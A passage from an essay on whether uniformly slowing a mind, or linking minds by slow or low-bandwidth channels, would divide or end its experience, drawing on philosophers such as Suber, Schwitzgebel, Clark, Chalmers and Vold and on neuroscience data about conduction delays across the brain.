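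In the balloon example, only the air inside slows down, so the slowing isn't uniform. If the molecules inside move at a tenth of their usual speed, each one hits the rubber a tenth as hard and a tenth as often, so at the same density the pressure drops to a hundredth. The balloon shrinks because the outside air and the stretched rubber still push inwards as hard as before. If the outside air slowed too, and the rubber's pull also fell to a hundredth, the forces would still balance and the balloon would stay the same size. For consciousness to behave like the balloon, it would have to depend on a balance between the slowed brain and something that hasn't slowed.

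Suber's example of a book has the same structure. Someone who read one word a year would lose the story, but only because their brain still ran at its usual rate. Suber puts normal reading at about a tenth of a second per word, which is roughly 300 million times faster. If the reader's brain slowed by the same factor, each word would arrive when they were ready for it.

### A slow mind in a fast world

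Schwitzgebel invented a second species alongside the supersquids. The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths but have ten million tiny insects in place of neurons, and their thinking takes about ten times as long as ours. He stipulates that the slowness has no overall effect on their intelligence. Some of them settle on Earth, where they go to school, take jobs and win political office. Talking to them requires patience, but ordinary people all agree that they are conscious.

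The story makes a tenfold slowdown seem harmless. It is less useful for judging larger slowdowns, because the case for anthead experience rests on the antheads' behaviour, and slow behaviour is hard to recognize. A sentence that takes a person three seconds takes an anthead thirty. At a thousandth of human speed it would take 50 minutes, and at a millionth it would take about 35 days and probably nobody would recognize it as speech. Observers would then lose their evidence that the speaker has experiences, though the speaker might still have them.

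Antheads also have to live in a world that moves at its usual speed. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react to a car, an anthead takes two and a half seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 35 metres in that time. Schwitzgebel has the Earth's inhabitants make some allowances for the newcomers' slowness. Without those allowances, antheads might not seem very intelligent.

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond won't survive, however complex it is. But only speed relative to the environment matters. If the important events in some universe happened a hundred times more slowly than in ours, an intelligence there could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, though it would be hopeless if brought here.

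Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans tied together with string and about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he thinks we might reasonably call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He denies that anything mysterious happens above a critical speed. Slowing the outside world enough, if that made sense, would have the same effect as speeding up the beer cans.

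Dennett's argument bears much more on intelligence than on unity. A creature too slow to avoid a car fails as a whole, and its failure is no reason to think it contains several subjects. At most, Dennett gives a reason to say that a very slow system has no mind, and even that depends on what we count as a mind, since he sets the problem of consciousness aside in the essay. Suber distinguishes the "external" speed a creature needs to survive from the "internal" speed, if any, that it needs to have experience. He argues that if Dennett is right, there is no minimum internal speed, because a slower world could contain slower intelligences. That follows for intelligence, but experience might still require a minimum speed.

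A mismatch in speed between a slow mind and the world would change what the mind experienced. With a window of 100 seconds, a day would contain only 864 windows, and a visitor might come in, speak and leave within one of them. Mogensen (2025) observes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that if time itself slowed, we would slow with it and presumably wouldn't notice. But becoming aware of a gap between our own speed and that of outside events could make time seem to pass unusually fast or slowly. To someone running a thousand times slower than normal, twelve hours of daylight would seem to last 43 seconds. The sights and sounds would be a blur, but the person could still experience them together.

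### The Chinese room and the luminous room

People often reject the idea of a slow mind without asking what slowness would do to it. The most famous example of a slow system that people find hard to accept as a mind is the Chinese room, which John Searle introduced in 1980. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) describes a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes according to the rules and hands back good answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

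None of the premises of Searle's Chinese room argument is about speed. But Suber suspects that the room's slowness accounts for much of the argument's appeal, because it is hard to believe that something working at the pace of a post office could be intelligent. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) are also tempted to complain that the room would work with "absurd slowness". They report Searle's reply that speed is irrelevant because a slow thinker is still a thinker, a point on which he agrees with the defenders of slow minds.

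The Churchlands reply with an analogy to light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. The critic is wrong because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, and the waves it produces are too long and weak for a human eye to detect. The Churchlands think Searle's room may mislead us in the same way, by presenting thought in a form we can't recognize.

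Searle objects that the cases differ because waves have physical effects whatever anyone takes them to mean, whereas a program's symbols have no causal powers beyond triggering the next step. He could shuffle the same symbols and treat them as moves in a chess game. Speeding up the room wouldn't answer this objection. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books after his 1995 review of Dennett, he similarly complained that in *Fast Thinking* Dennett assumes that whatever behaves as if it had a mind has one, which is what the Chinese room is supposed to challenge.

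So the luminous room weakens one reason for siding with Searle, but it doesn't refute him or show that slow systems think. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. Their doubts are about its design, which is nothing like a brain's. They react differently to a system that copies a brain's connections, using one person per neuron and one child per synapse. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and about a thousand connections each, this would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands say it might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should assume by default that it would think.

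Psychologists have tested whether speed affects how readily we see a mind in something. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, showed 63 students films of robots, toy figures and moving shapes at slow, medium and fast speeds. The students rated the figures and shapes as more conscious, thoughtful and intelligent when these moved at about the speed of a person. In another experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob eating its way down a street. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people behind it moved as fast as the blob, about a third as fast, or more than three times as fast. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when its speed matched the people's.

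The effect in the blob experiment was small, and it may not be specifically about minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, found that people walking at an average speed are judged more favourably in general than slow or fast walkers. Both studies concern how fast things move, not how fast signals travel inside them. Still, they are a reason to distrust our first reaction to a room that takes a year to answer a question. If people see less mind in a blob because pedestrians are hurrying past it, their sense that something is too slow to be conscious isn't good evidence about whether it is conscious.

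### Could experience need a fixed speed?

Distrusting the intuition doesn't show that slow minds are possible. Light suggests how speed could matter. Green light is an electromagnetic wave that oscillates about 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times a second. If we slow the oscillation a millionfold, we get a radio wave, which is also electromagnetic but isn't green, even if we preserve the relative timing of its peaks. Suppose that an experience of pain is identical with some process in the brain, and that the rate of the process is part of what makes it that process, as frequency is part of what makes light green. Then a uniformly slowed brain would have a different experience or none, even though the ratios between its signal delays stayed the same.

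It is hard to find anyone who argues for a minimum speed on these grounds. Searle holds that specific biological processes cause consciousness, but he never names a speed they must have. His example is certain kinds of thirst, which come from neurons in the hypothalamus firing in response to a particular peptide, and Suber's knob leaves the same neurons responding to the same peptide. Searle's view is compatible with a minimum speed or with none. He compares the mind to digestion, and a stomach that took five and a half months over a meal instead of four hours would still be digesting it. He also compares it to a car engine, which would stall if its fuel burned a thousand times more slowly while everything else stayed the same.

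The clearest named opponent is George Dyson, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). According to Suber, who finds the analogy obscure, Dyson compares the mind to turbulence: the speed of water matters decisively to whether its flow is turbulent, so the speed of information should matter decisively to mind. Engineers predict turbulence with the Reynolds number:

Re = vL / ν

Here v is the speed of the flow, L is the width of the pipe, and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, which measures how quickly internal friction evens out the motion. Flow in a pipe is usually smooth when the Reynolds number is below about 2,000 and turbulent when it is above about 4,000. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a 2-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 20,000. Slowing only the water to a tenth of that speed lowers the number to 2,000, and the turbulence dies out. In a pipe ten times as wide,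 the slower water is turbulent again. But if everything slowed equally, the viscosity would drop along with the speed, and the number wouldn't change. Like the delay ratio, the Reynolds number has no units, so turbulence would survive uniform slowing.

A defender of a minimum speed could drop the analogies and propose a basic law that there is no experience below a certain number of events per second. Such a law is coherent, but it would have to measure the rate by the system's own clock, because relativity implies that a traveller passing us at 99.5% of the speed of light runs about ten times slow by our clocks, and the traveller is surely no less conscious. The law would also mean that a person slowed to just below the limit could sincerely report being in pain, for the same internal reasons as before, and be wrong.

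Slowing everything equally could divide a mind only under a different law, one that fixed the integration window at the same length for every mind. Suppose that window is 100 milliseconds, and that a brain has delays of 20 milliseconds between distant regions and 2 milliseconds between neighbouring ones. A tenfold slowdown would stretch these to 200 and 20 milliseconds. Neighbouring regions could still combine their activity within the window, but distant ones couldn't, so one subject might break up into several local ones before experience disappeared altogether.

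The evidence for a universal window is poor. Measured windows in people vary with the task, the person and the rhythm of the stimulus. Species also differ in how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. Mogensen reports figures of around 60 flashes per second for people, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If all these animals are conscious, experience doesn't require one exact speed. But flicker tests measure how finely vision resolves time, not how fast the whole brain works, and a sixfold range among living animals is weak evidence about what would happen in a mind running at a thousandth of human speed.

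Nobody can test this by slowing everything in a real brain equally. Cooling is the nearest thing to Suber's knob, but it slows chemical reactions much more than it slows diffusion, so it changes the timing of the brain's processes relative to one another. If a cooled brain lost consciousness, that change could be the cause, so we couldn't tell whether slowness alone was enough.

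## Do the links have to be as fast and rich as those inside a brain?

A neuron affects others in its own brain very quickly. It can also affect neurons in someone else's brain through speech and behaviour, but much more slowly. Suber recalls hearing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggest that minds are separate only because this exchange between brains is slow.

Suber draws an argument from Hofstadter's passing remark. People seem to be separate selves even though neurons in different people exchange information, so the rate of exchange matters, at least to where one self stops and another starts. By this standard, two brains are separate because communication is much slower between them than within them, so slowing everything equally wouldn't divide a mind. But faster links between people would gradually remove the boundary between them, and Suber accepts that a self could expand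 to include other people and even machines.

"Slowly" can't refer to the time signals take to travel here. Sound crosses a metre of air in about 3 milliseconds, which is less time than many signals take to cross a brain. Conversation is slow because each word takes a few tenths of a second to say, and because the speaker has to put thoughts into words and the listener has to interpret them. The links between people differ from those between brain regions mainly in their bandwidth and in the work needed to encode and interpret each message.

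Suber also raises the objection that a neuron can signal to particular neurons in its own brain, but speech can't pick out particular neurons in a listener. The cells that respond to a sentence may differ between listeners, or in the same listener from one day to the next. Suber isn't sure whether this matters, and wonders if a well-attuned listener could be affected just as precisely. If it does matter, faster speech wouldn't merge two minds, because someone who could follow a thousand words a second would still be receiving sentences that their own brain had to interpret.

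### Why Clark and Chalmers kept consciousness in the head

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They say the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so the address in it is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up.

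Clark and Chalmers didn't think that Otto's experience extends into the notebook. *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* (Vold 2015) examines the reasons they later gave. Chalmers suggested in 2008 that consciousness may require "direct access to information on an extremely high bandwidth", and that our conscious connection to our surroundings has too little bandwidth. A year later, Clark added that experience may depend on gathering and combining information so quickly that, in humans, only neural tissue can do it.

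Clark took support from Chris Eliasmith, who had pointed out that bodies have mass and therefore act as low-pass filters on what the brain sends out into the world. A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. In the simplest kind, a signal that varies f times a second keeps this fraction of its strength:

1 / √(1 + (f/c)²)

Here c is the filter's cutoff frequency. Suppose an arm behaves like a filter with a cutoff of 5 cycles per second. If the brain's command varies once a second, 98% of the variation shows up in the arm's movement. At 40 times a second only 12% does, and at 1,000 times a second only 0.5%. Eliasmith says that nothing comparable impedes the flow of information between brain areas.

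The filter removes bandwidth, which Eliasmith treats as the same thing as "speed of information flow." The two are different, because a long delay doesn't have to filter anything out. A recording of a symphony played an hour late still has all its high notes.

Filtering matters to Clark because he suspects that experience requires distant groups of neurons to fire in step to within a millisecond, which is a disputed hypothesis. If he is right, muscles and notebooks can influence the process but can't take part in it. However, millisecond synchrony doesn't require short delays, any more than synchronized clocks do. The argument therefore draws on several different properties:

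| Step | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Experience needs direct access to a lot of information (Chalmers) | Directness and bandwidth |
| The body filters out rapid changes (Eliasmith) | Bandwidth |
| Experience needs millisecond synchrony (Clark) | Precise timing |
| Only neural tissue combines information fast enough (Clark) | Processing speed and delay |

Only the last step of Clark's argument would rule out a link just for being slow, and he supports that step mainly with the one about synchrony. The argument is much better at explaining why a notebook isn't part of Otto's experience than at showing that a rich, direct but slow link couldn't be.

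### What Vold's reply shows

Vold considers three things that Clark and Chalmers might mean, and argues that each is probably false. One is that nothing non-neural can exchange information as fast as neurons do. She replies that computers already perform more operations per second than brains. Her reply concerns processing speed, not the speed of links, but optical fibre also carries signals faster than neurons do.

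They might also mean that neurons can't exchange information with anything else fast enough. Vold answers that vision already brings in information at least as fast as the brain can handle it, and that what we see changes in approximately real time. This is a good reply to Chalmers, who had described our connection to the environment as low-bandwidth. It is a weaker reply to Eliasmith, whose filter affects outgoing signals, because recurrent exchange has to be fast in both directions. Light reaches the eye almost instantly, but the brain can respond only by moving something, such as the eyes, a hand or the mouth, which is slower.

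Finally, they might mean that only neurons have direct access to one another's information. Vold argues that her eyes' access to the scene in front of her is no more direct than her access through her glasses, so adding something artificial doesn't make access indirect.

She also argues that speed and bandwidth wouldn't matter even if Clark and Chalmers were right about the facts. The parts of a mechanical watch move at different speeds, and the watch works as long as each part does its job at the right time. This analogy shows that a slow part can belong to a fast system, but the part still has to meet its deadlines. Suppose a brain region needs a reply from an outside device within 100 milliseconds, and the device takes 40 milliseconds to respond. If signals take 20 milliseconds each way, the reply arrives after 80 milliseconds, but if they take 60 each way, it arrives after 160, which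 is too late.

Vold also questions why only conscious states should need speed. Clark answers that a standing belief, such as Otto's belief about the museum's address, can be stored in a notebook until it is needed, whereas experience has to be constructed from moment to moment. Vold replies that some unconscious processes are fast too. An experienced driver steers and brakes without thinking, and the processes that control this have to respond quickly to changes on the road. If unconscious processes also need speed, she argues, then the objection to extended consciousness threatens the extended mind as well.

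Her driving example shows that fast links matter for things other than consciousness. They could still be necessary for consciousness, just as oxygen is necessary for both fire and rust. Clark could accept that skilled driving needs fast links, keep the notebook as an example of a belief that doesn't need them, and still say that experience does.

To show that experience could extend beyond the brain, Vold imagines the iCog, a device worn around the ear. It holds silicon chips that replace someone's failing neurons, and a wire connects it to the remaining neurons. If the chips play exactly the same role as the lost neurons, it is hard to see why their location should matter. Vold then replaces the silicon with living neurons, joined to the brain by a long axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals). In that case, she says, speed, bandwidth and access "can't possibly be relevant".

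Links made of neurons could still be slower and carry less information than those inside a brain, because using neurons determines only what the links are made of. At 10 metres per second, every 10 centimetres of axon adds 10 milliseconds, so a signal would take a second to reach an iCog at the end of a 10-metre axon. A single axon carries at most a few hundred impulses a second, while each neuron in a brain has about a thousand connections. An iCog connected by one long axon would therefore exchange much less information with the rest of the brain than the tissue it replaced.

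So Vold shows that the gap between neural and other links could be closed, but not that it wouldn't matter if it stayed open. Her opponents had already accepted much of what she shows. Clark described the need for neural tissue as a contingent fact about human beings, and Chalmers granted that a module worn on a belt could replace part of the physical basis of consciousness in some possible world.

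### Direct links can still be slow

Chalmers later gave up the bandwidth explanation in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, mostly because of Vold's point about vision. A great deal of information reaches the eye, and although attention limits how much of it we can use, it also limits our use of information already in the brain.

Chalmers now thinks information is conscious only if it is directly available for controlling reasoning and action. The address in Otto's notebook has to travel from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to whatever controls his behaviour. Information already in the right part of his brain has to cover only part of the last stage. This also gives Chalmers an answer to the example of glasses. Glasses don't make access to a scene less direct, but the scene is outside the brain with or without them, and the person has to perceive it.

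"Direct" here means that the information doesn't pass through perception or action. It doesn't mean nearby. Chalmers accepts that an external silicon circuit could be part of the basis of experience if wires or radio transmitters connected it straight to the brain. Directness, delay and bandwidth can therefore vary separately, as these examples show:

| Link | One-way delay | Bandwidth | Direct? |
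| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light from a page to a reader's eye | 1 nanosecond | Very high | No |
| Speech across a table | 3 ms | Low | No |
| Nerve fibres between the halves of a brain | Roughly 20 ms | Very high | Yes |
| Radio to a replacement brain circuit on the Moon | 1.3 s | Potentially very high | Yes |

The circuit on the Moon satisfies the requirement of directness, which doesn't mention time. But the external circuits Chalmers has in mind play the same role as the tissue they replace, and a circuit with a 2.6-second round trip can't do that while the rest of the brain runs at its usual speed. So delay still matters on his account if it changes what the circuit does. A circuit for recognizing faces would be useless at that distance, though one for slowly adjusting someone's mood might work almost normally.

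Chalmers doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, since a defender of extended consciousness can deny that experience needs direct availability. Others have continued to defend the idea. Vold (2020), in *Can Consciousness Extend?*, again applies the argument from Otto to experience and also considers the distributed nervous systems of octopuses and bee collectives. Telakivi, in *Extending the extended mind*, argues that anyone who accepts that thinking extends into the environment must accept that experience sometimes does too. One could agree with both and still think that a slow enough link would split a subject, because showing that experience can extend beyond the head doesn't explain what unifies it.

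### Aliens whose signals take hours

Schwitzgebel tests Clark's idea on beings that aren't human. He allows that Clark may be right about people and other animals on Earth, and asks what would follow if any consciousness required fast, parallel, synchronized processing. If we discovered that some people, outwardly just like us, thought one step at a time but extremely fast, it would be strange to conclude that they had no experiences. He makes the same point with the planet-sized aliens, whose processes run in parallel but with delays of hours.

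The serial thinkers process information very fast but do nothing in parallel, so they count against the claim that unity requires parallelism, but not against the claim that it requires speed. The aliens are relevant to delay, but everything in their minds is slow, so their delay ratio could be the same as ours.

Hofstadter's standard would then count such an alien as one mind. To test the relative standard, we would need an alien whose regions each thought at human speed but whose messages took two hours to pass between them. Each region would go through 72,000 windows of 100 milliseconds before a message arrived. The regions would be more like people writing letters to one another, and Schwitzgebel's argument gives us little reason to call them one subject. Their behaviour might be our best evidence of whether they are one subject, but regions that took hours to exchange messages would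 probably not behave like a single person when something urgent happened.

### How much information does a country exchange?

Schwitzgebel uses the planet-sized aliens to defend the claim that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He means that the country would literally have its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its citizens. One objection is that people exchange far less information than neurons do, so he estimates how much they exchange.

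A human brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons. The United States has only about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> people, but each eye has about 10<sup>8</sup> light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans see is the work of other people. If 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as exchange between people, then

3 × 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> × 1/300 = 10<sup>14</sup>

which matches the number of connections in a brain. Schwitzgebel also offers a figure for bandwidth. If one American in 300 is watching internet video at a million bits per second, that alone transfers 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second.

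These figures are less impressive per person than in total. The visual estimate gives each American about 330,000 "connections" to other people, while the 10<sup>14</sup> inside their own head are 300 million times as many. The country's total is large because it has many people, not because any of them are closely connected. The video figure counts the bits that viewers receive, so if all million viewers watched the same film, the total would still be 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, even though only a million different bits were sent each second and the viewers sent nothing back.

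The amount of data a link carries per second also doesn't determine how long the data takes to arrive. A lorry carrying 1,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each on a 24-hour journey moves about 1.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, nearly twice as much as all that video, but each bit takes a day to arrive.

Schwitzgebel admits that a simple download wouldn't create experience even at 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second, and that the information has to be organized to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour. He thinks the United States is organized this way too. It responds to attacks, watches for asteroids, counts its population in a census and announces its opinions to other countries. On speed, he would presumably point to the planet-sized aliens. But their parts are as slow as their links, whereas Americans think at the usual human rate while their country takes weeks or years to decide.

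Chalmers suggested a different objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. A mammoth-like creature might be controlled by two tiny people who sit in its hump and talk constantly. Nearly all its intelligence would come from the two people's abilities, and very little from how they are connected, so we might deny that the creature has any experience of its own. The same could be true of the United States. Schwitzgebel replies that two people talking is very different from a massive exchange among 300 million, and that a rabbit's specialized subsystems may also do most of the processing and then pass on the results. This makes quantity relevant again, but as a reason to think that the country's abilities depend on its connections. It would be better to show that directly, by finding something the country can do mainly because of how its people are connected.

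Even if Schwitzgebel is right, that wouldn't show that slow links can unify the experiences of the things they join. No one would experience one citizen's headache together with another's view of the sea. The United States would be an extra subject, and its links could support its own experience without merging its citizens' experiences.

### Is it enough to be better connected inside than outside?

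Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use a more exact version of the relative standard to reject the idea that the United States is conscious. They defend integrated information theory, which measures a system's integration by a number called Φ (phi). Φ is how much the system's causal structure changes when it is cut where the cut makes the least difference. Two people in conversation form a system with a Φ above zero, but each brain has a much higher Φ. According to the theory, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious, so each person has an experience and the pair has none.

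The theory also selects the timescale on which a system is most integrated. Tononi and Koch put this at about a hundred milliseconds for human experience. Delay could matter because a link that takes an hour would contribute nothing on that timescale, however much information it carried. But nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain, so we can't yet use the theory to work out how slow a link would have to be, or how little it would have to carry, to divide one.

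Schwitzgebel objects that counting only the maximum makes people's experience depend on what happens around them. If a country held a large enough election with enough questions on the ballot, its integration could overtake that of each voter's brain. All the voters would lose consciousness while continuing to talk and act as before, and a single postal vote could be enough to cause this. Hofstadter's remark doesn't have this consequence, because it concerns only where one self ends and another begins. But it gives no way to decide how much slower a link must be to mark a boundary.

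### Links between living brains

Direct links between human brains already exist, but they carry very little information. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes BrainNet, a 2019 system in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two players saw the whole screen, and electrodes on their scalps picked up their decisions about whether to rotate a block. The system sent these decisions over the internet to the third player, who couldn't see the game, and delivered them by magnetically stimulating the visual part of the brain. The link bypassed the third player's eyes and ears, but each decision amounted to about one bit, and telling the player what to do would have been faster.

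Zohny and Savulescu mention two other devices that carry more information, turning brain activity into sentences at 62 and 78 words per minute, about half the usual speed of conversation. The output is in words, so a second person would still have to read or hear it. The devices improve the path out of the brain, where Eliasmith saw an obstacle, but they don't give one brain access to particular neurons in another.

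Zohny and Savulescu think that bypassing the senses could greatly increase bandwidth, and that faster and more detailed sharing would make a couple more like the two halves of one brain. They judge how far two minds have merged by bandwidth, but also by how stable the link is, how much control each person keeps, whether either needs the other's brain to recall a memory or have an experience, and whether the two think of themselves as one. A couple could score high on some of these and low on others, so Zohny and Savulescu expect mergers to come in degrees.

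The neuroscientist Christof Koch expects a more sudden change. In a passage from his 2019 book that GeekWire quotes, he imagines a bridge between two brains becoming so complete that both people cease to exist and a single "über-mind" replaces them. This follows from the theory he shares with Tononi, in which only the whole is conscious once the joined brains have a higher Φ than either has alone. Tononi and Koch likewise predict that if traffic through the roughly 200 million fibres joining the two halves of a brain fell gradually, there would be a point at which a minimal further change turned one experience into two.

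A good enough brain-to-brain link would make it easy to separate the effects of bandwidth and delay. With two people in the same room, engineers could keep the bandwidth fixed and delay every signal by 10 milliseconds, then 100, then a second. If the pair had been reporting a single experience, we could find out whether their reports began to differ at some delay, and whether that delay was shorter for catching a ball than for enjoying a piece of music. BrainNet can't be used for this because it carries one bit at a time, which gives two people almost nothing to experience together.

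## How does the brain's experience hold together despite its delays?

Ordinary brains already have the kind of delays that such an experiment would add. A signal takes a few milliseconds to travel between some brain regions and tens of milliseconds between others, and signals that leave one region together may reach another at different times. Yet people usually experience a friend's face and voice together.

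### How long signals take to cross a brain

The speed of a nerve fibre depends mainly on its thickness and on whether it has myelin, a fatty wrapping that stops electrical current from leaking out. Bare fibres typically conduct at 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and myelinated ones at up to 150. The thinnest bare fibres in the cortex are slower still, at about 0.2 metres per second according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice. The longest connections between areas of the human cortex are about 15 centimetres long, according to *Standing and travelling waves in a spherical brain model*. The table shows how long a signal would take to travel that far.

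| Type of fibre | Speed | Time to travel 15 cm | Delay ratio for a 100 ms window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin, bare fibre in the cortex | 0.2 m/s | 750 ms | 7.5 |
| Thicker bare fibre | 2 m/s | 75 ms | 0.75 |
| Typical long connection in an adult's cortex | 5 m/s | 30 ms | 0.3 |
| Fastest connections in a healthy brain | 60 m/s | 2.5 ms | 0.025 |
| Fastest myelinated fibres | 150 m/s | 1 ms | 0.01 |

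If a brain had only thin, bare fibres, a signal would take seven windows to cross it. In a real brain, a typical long connection is fast enough for a signal to reach the other end and a return signal to come back within one window.

The figure for adults comes from *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023), a study of 74 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains in preparation for surgery. The researchers sent a one-millisecond pulse into one spot and timed the first clear response elsewhere. In adults this response usually peaked 20 to 30 milliseconds later, which implies speeds of 3 to 6 metres per second along the long bundles of fibres. The true conduction delays are probably a little shorter, because the receiving neurons also need time to respond. Signals took about as long to reach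 neighbouring folds of the cortex, because the short fibres there carried them at only 2 to 3 metres per second.

In *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* (2022), Sorrentino, Petkoski and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole brain. They recorded the magnetic fields of resting brains and timed how long bursts of activity took to spread from region to region. In 20 healthy people, the speeds ranged from about 2 to 60 metres per second, and longer connections were generally faster. Some connections were about ten times as long as others, but their delays were only moderately longer. The researchers speculate that this gives the brain access to information from many places at once. The speeds are approximate because a burst can also reach a region indirectly.

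Thick fibres take up a lot of space, so a skull has room for only a few of them. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* explains that fast and slow fibres often run between the same two regions, and that electrical recordings tend to pick up the fast ones. If two fibres are both 10 centimetres long, and one conducts at 10 metres per second and the other at 2, impulses that set out together will arrive 40 milliseconds apart. A region therefore can't rely on signals arriving together, even when they all come from the same place.

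Average conduction speed also doesn't seem to change much when consciousness fades. *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed* estimated it in macaques at 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second at three levels of consciousness, with no significant difference between them, though a small difference might have gone undetected.

### How larger brains cope

Signals between the two halves of the brain mostly travel through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of fibres. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, estimated that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to travel one way along an average myelinated fibre joining the left and right temporal lobes. They thought this delay would be tolerable for a single crossing, but some computations may need the two sides to exchange signals repeatedly until they settle on an answer, and four round trips would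 take more than 200 milliseconds.

Ringo and colleagues suggested that the brain avoids this delay by gathering the neurons for each detailed, urgent task in one hemisphere. That would explain why the hemispheres specialize, and it predicts strong specialization in the large brains of elephants and whales. But *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* reports that a recent comparison across many mammals only partly supported the idea.

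If the conjecture is right, the brain copes with some delays by doing without fast exchange. The left hemisphere can work out the meaning of a sentence and send the right hemisphere only the result. This would explain how someone understands speech quickly, but not why they experience the meaning together with a face that the right hemisphere has recognized.

Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, used an electron microscope to measure callosal fibres from 14 primate species, including humans, to see how delays grow with brain size. In every species, most fibres were less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. From the thickness, they estimated that signals cross the brain in 3 to 9 milliseconds through the fast fibres and 11 to 38 milliseconds through fibres of median thickness, depending on the species.

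They published a *Correction to ‘The corpus callosum in primates’* the following month. Bennett used the corrected figures, which cover 15 individual animals, in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*. The heaviest brain had 148 times the mass of the lightest (the original abstract gives 97), but the delay was only about three times as long: 3.36 times for median fibres and 3.12 times for fast ones. Bennett's fit for the median fibres is

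delay ∝ (brain mass)<sup>0.224</sup>

so doubling a brain's mass lengthens the delay by about 17%. If brains kept the same shape and density as they grew, and their fibres kept the same speed, the delay would increase with the cube root of mass. It would then be 5.3 times as long in the heaviest brain. Thicker fibres seem to make up for some of the extra distance, but not all of it. The fit is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and Bennett doesn't correct for the fact that closely related species resemble one another.

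Thicker fibres may have helped less in our recent evolution. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates* (Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues, 2009) found that callosal fibres are slightly thicker and faster in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. By contrast, *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports that signals take about as long to cross between the hemispheres in rats as in monkeys and humans. These findings may be compatible, because electrical and magnetic tests probably detect the fastest fibres, while a microscope also shows the slow ones.

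György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer argued in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (2013) that the brain's main electrical rhythms have much the same frequencies across mammals, even though brain volume varies by a factor of several thousand. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, which might be expected to slow its rhythms, but Buzsáki and his colleagues think a small number of very thick, fast fibres between distant regions prevent this. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* adds that specialized hemispheres could serve the same purpose by reducing the need for signals to cross between them.

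A large brain therefore differs from a small one slowed down uniformly. If the integration window stays at 100 milliseconds while the median callosal delay grows from 11 to 38 milliseconds, the delay ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.38. A reply can still arrive before the window closes, but with less time to spare.

### What perception does with late information

Some delays arise before a signal reaches the brain. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, while light arrives almost at once. But the ear takes only about 1 millisecond to turn sound into nerve signals, while the eye takes about 50 to do the same with light, according to *Depth Cues and Perceived Audiovisual Synchrony of Biological Motion*. On these figures, the sound of a handclap two metres away becomes a nerve signal about 43 milliseconds before the sight of it does. At about 16 metres, both would become nerve signals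 at the same time. People generally perceive a clap as a single event at both distances.

The brain can also use information that arrives late to determine how it perceives an earlier event. David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski tested this in *Motion Integration and Postdiction in Visual Awareness* (2000). People watched a ring move across a screen while a white disc flashed briefly inside it. The ring then carried on, stopped or reversed. Although the ring's movement before the flash was always the same, where people judged the flash to have been depended on what the ring did next. When the ring carried on, the flash seemed to trail behind it. When the ring stopped, the flash seemed to be in the right place, and when the ring reversed, the flash seemed displaced in the other direction.

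Eagleman and Sejnowski concluded that what we see at a given moment depends on what happens in roughly the next 80 milliseconds. Other vision scientists replied that the brain might process the moving ring faster than the flash, and so pair the flash with a later position of the ring. In both explanations, we experience the flash together with something that happened after it.

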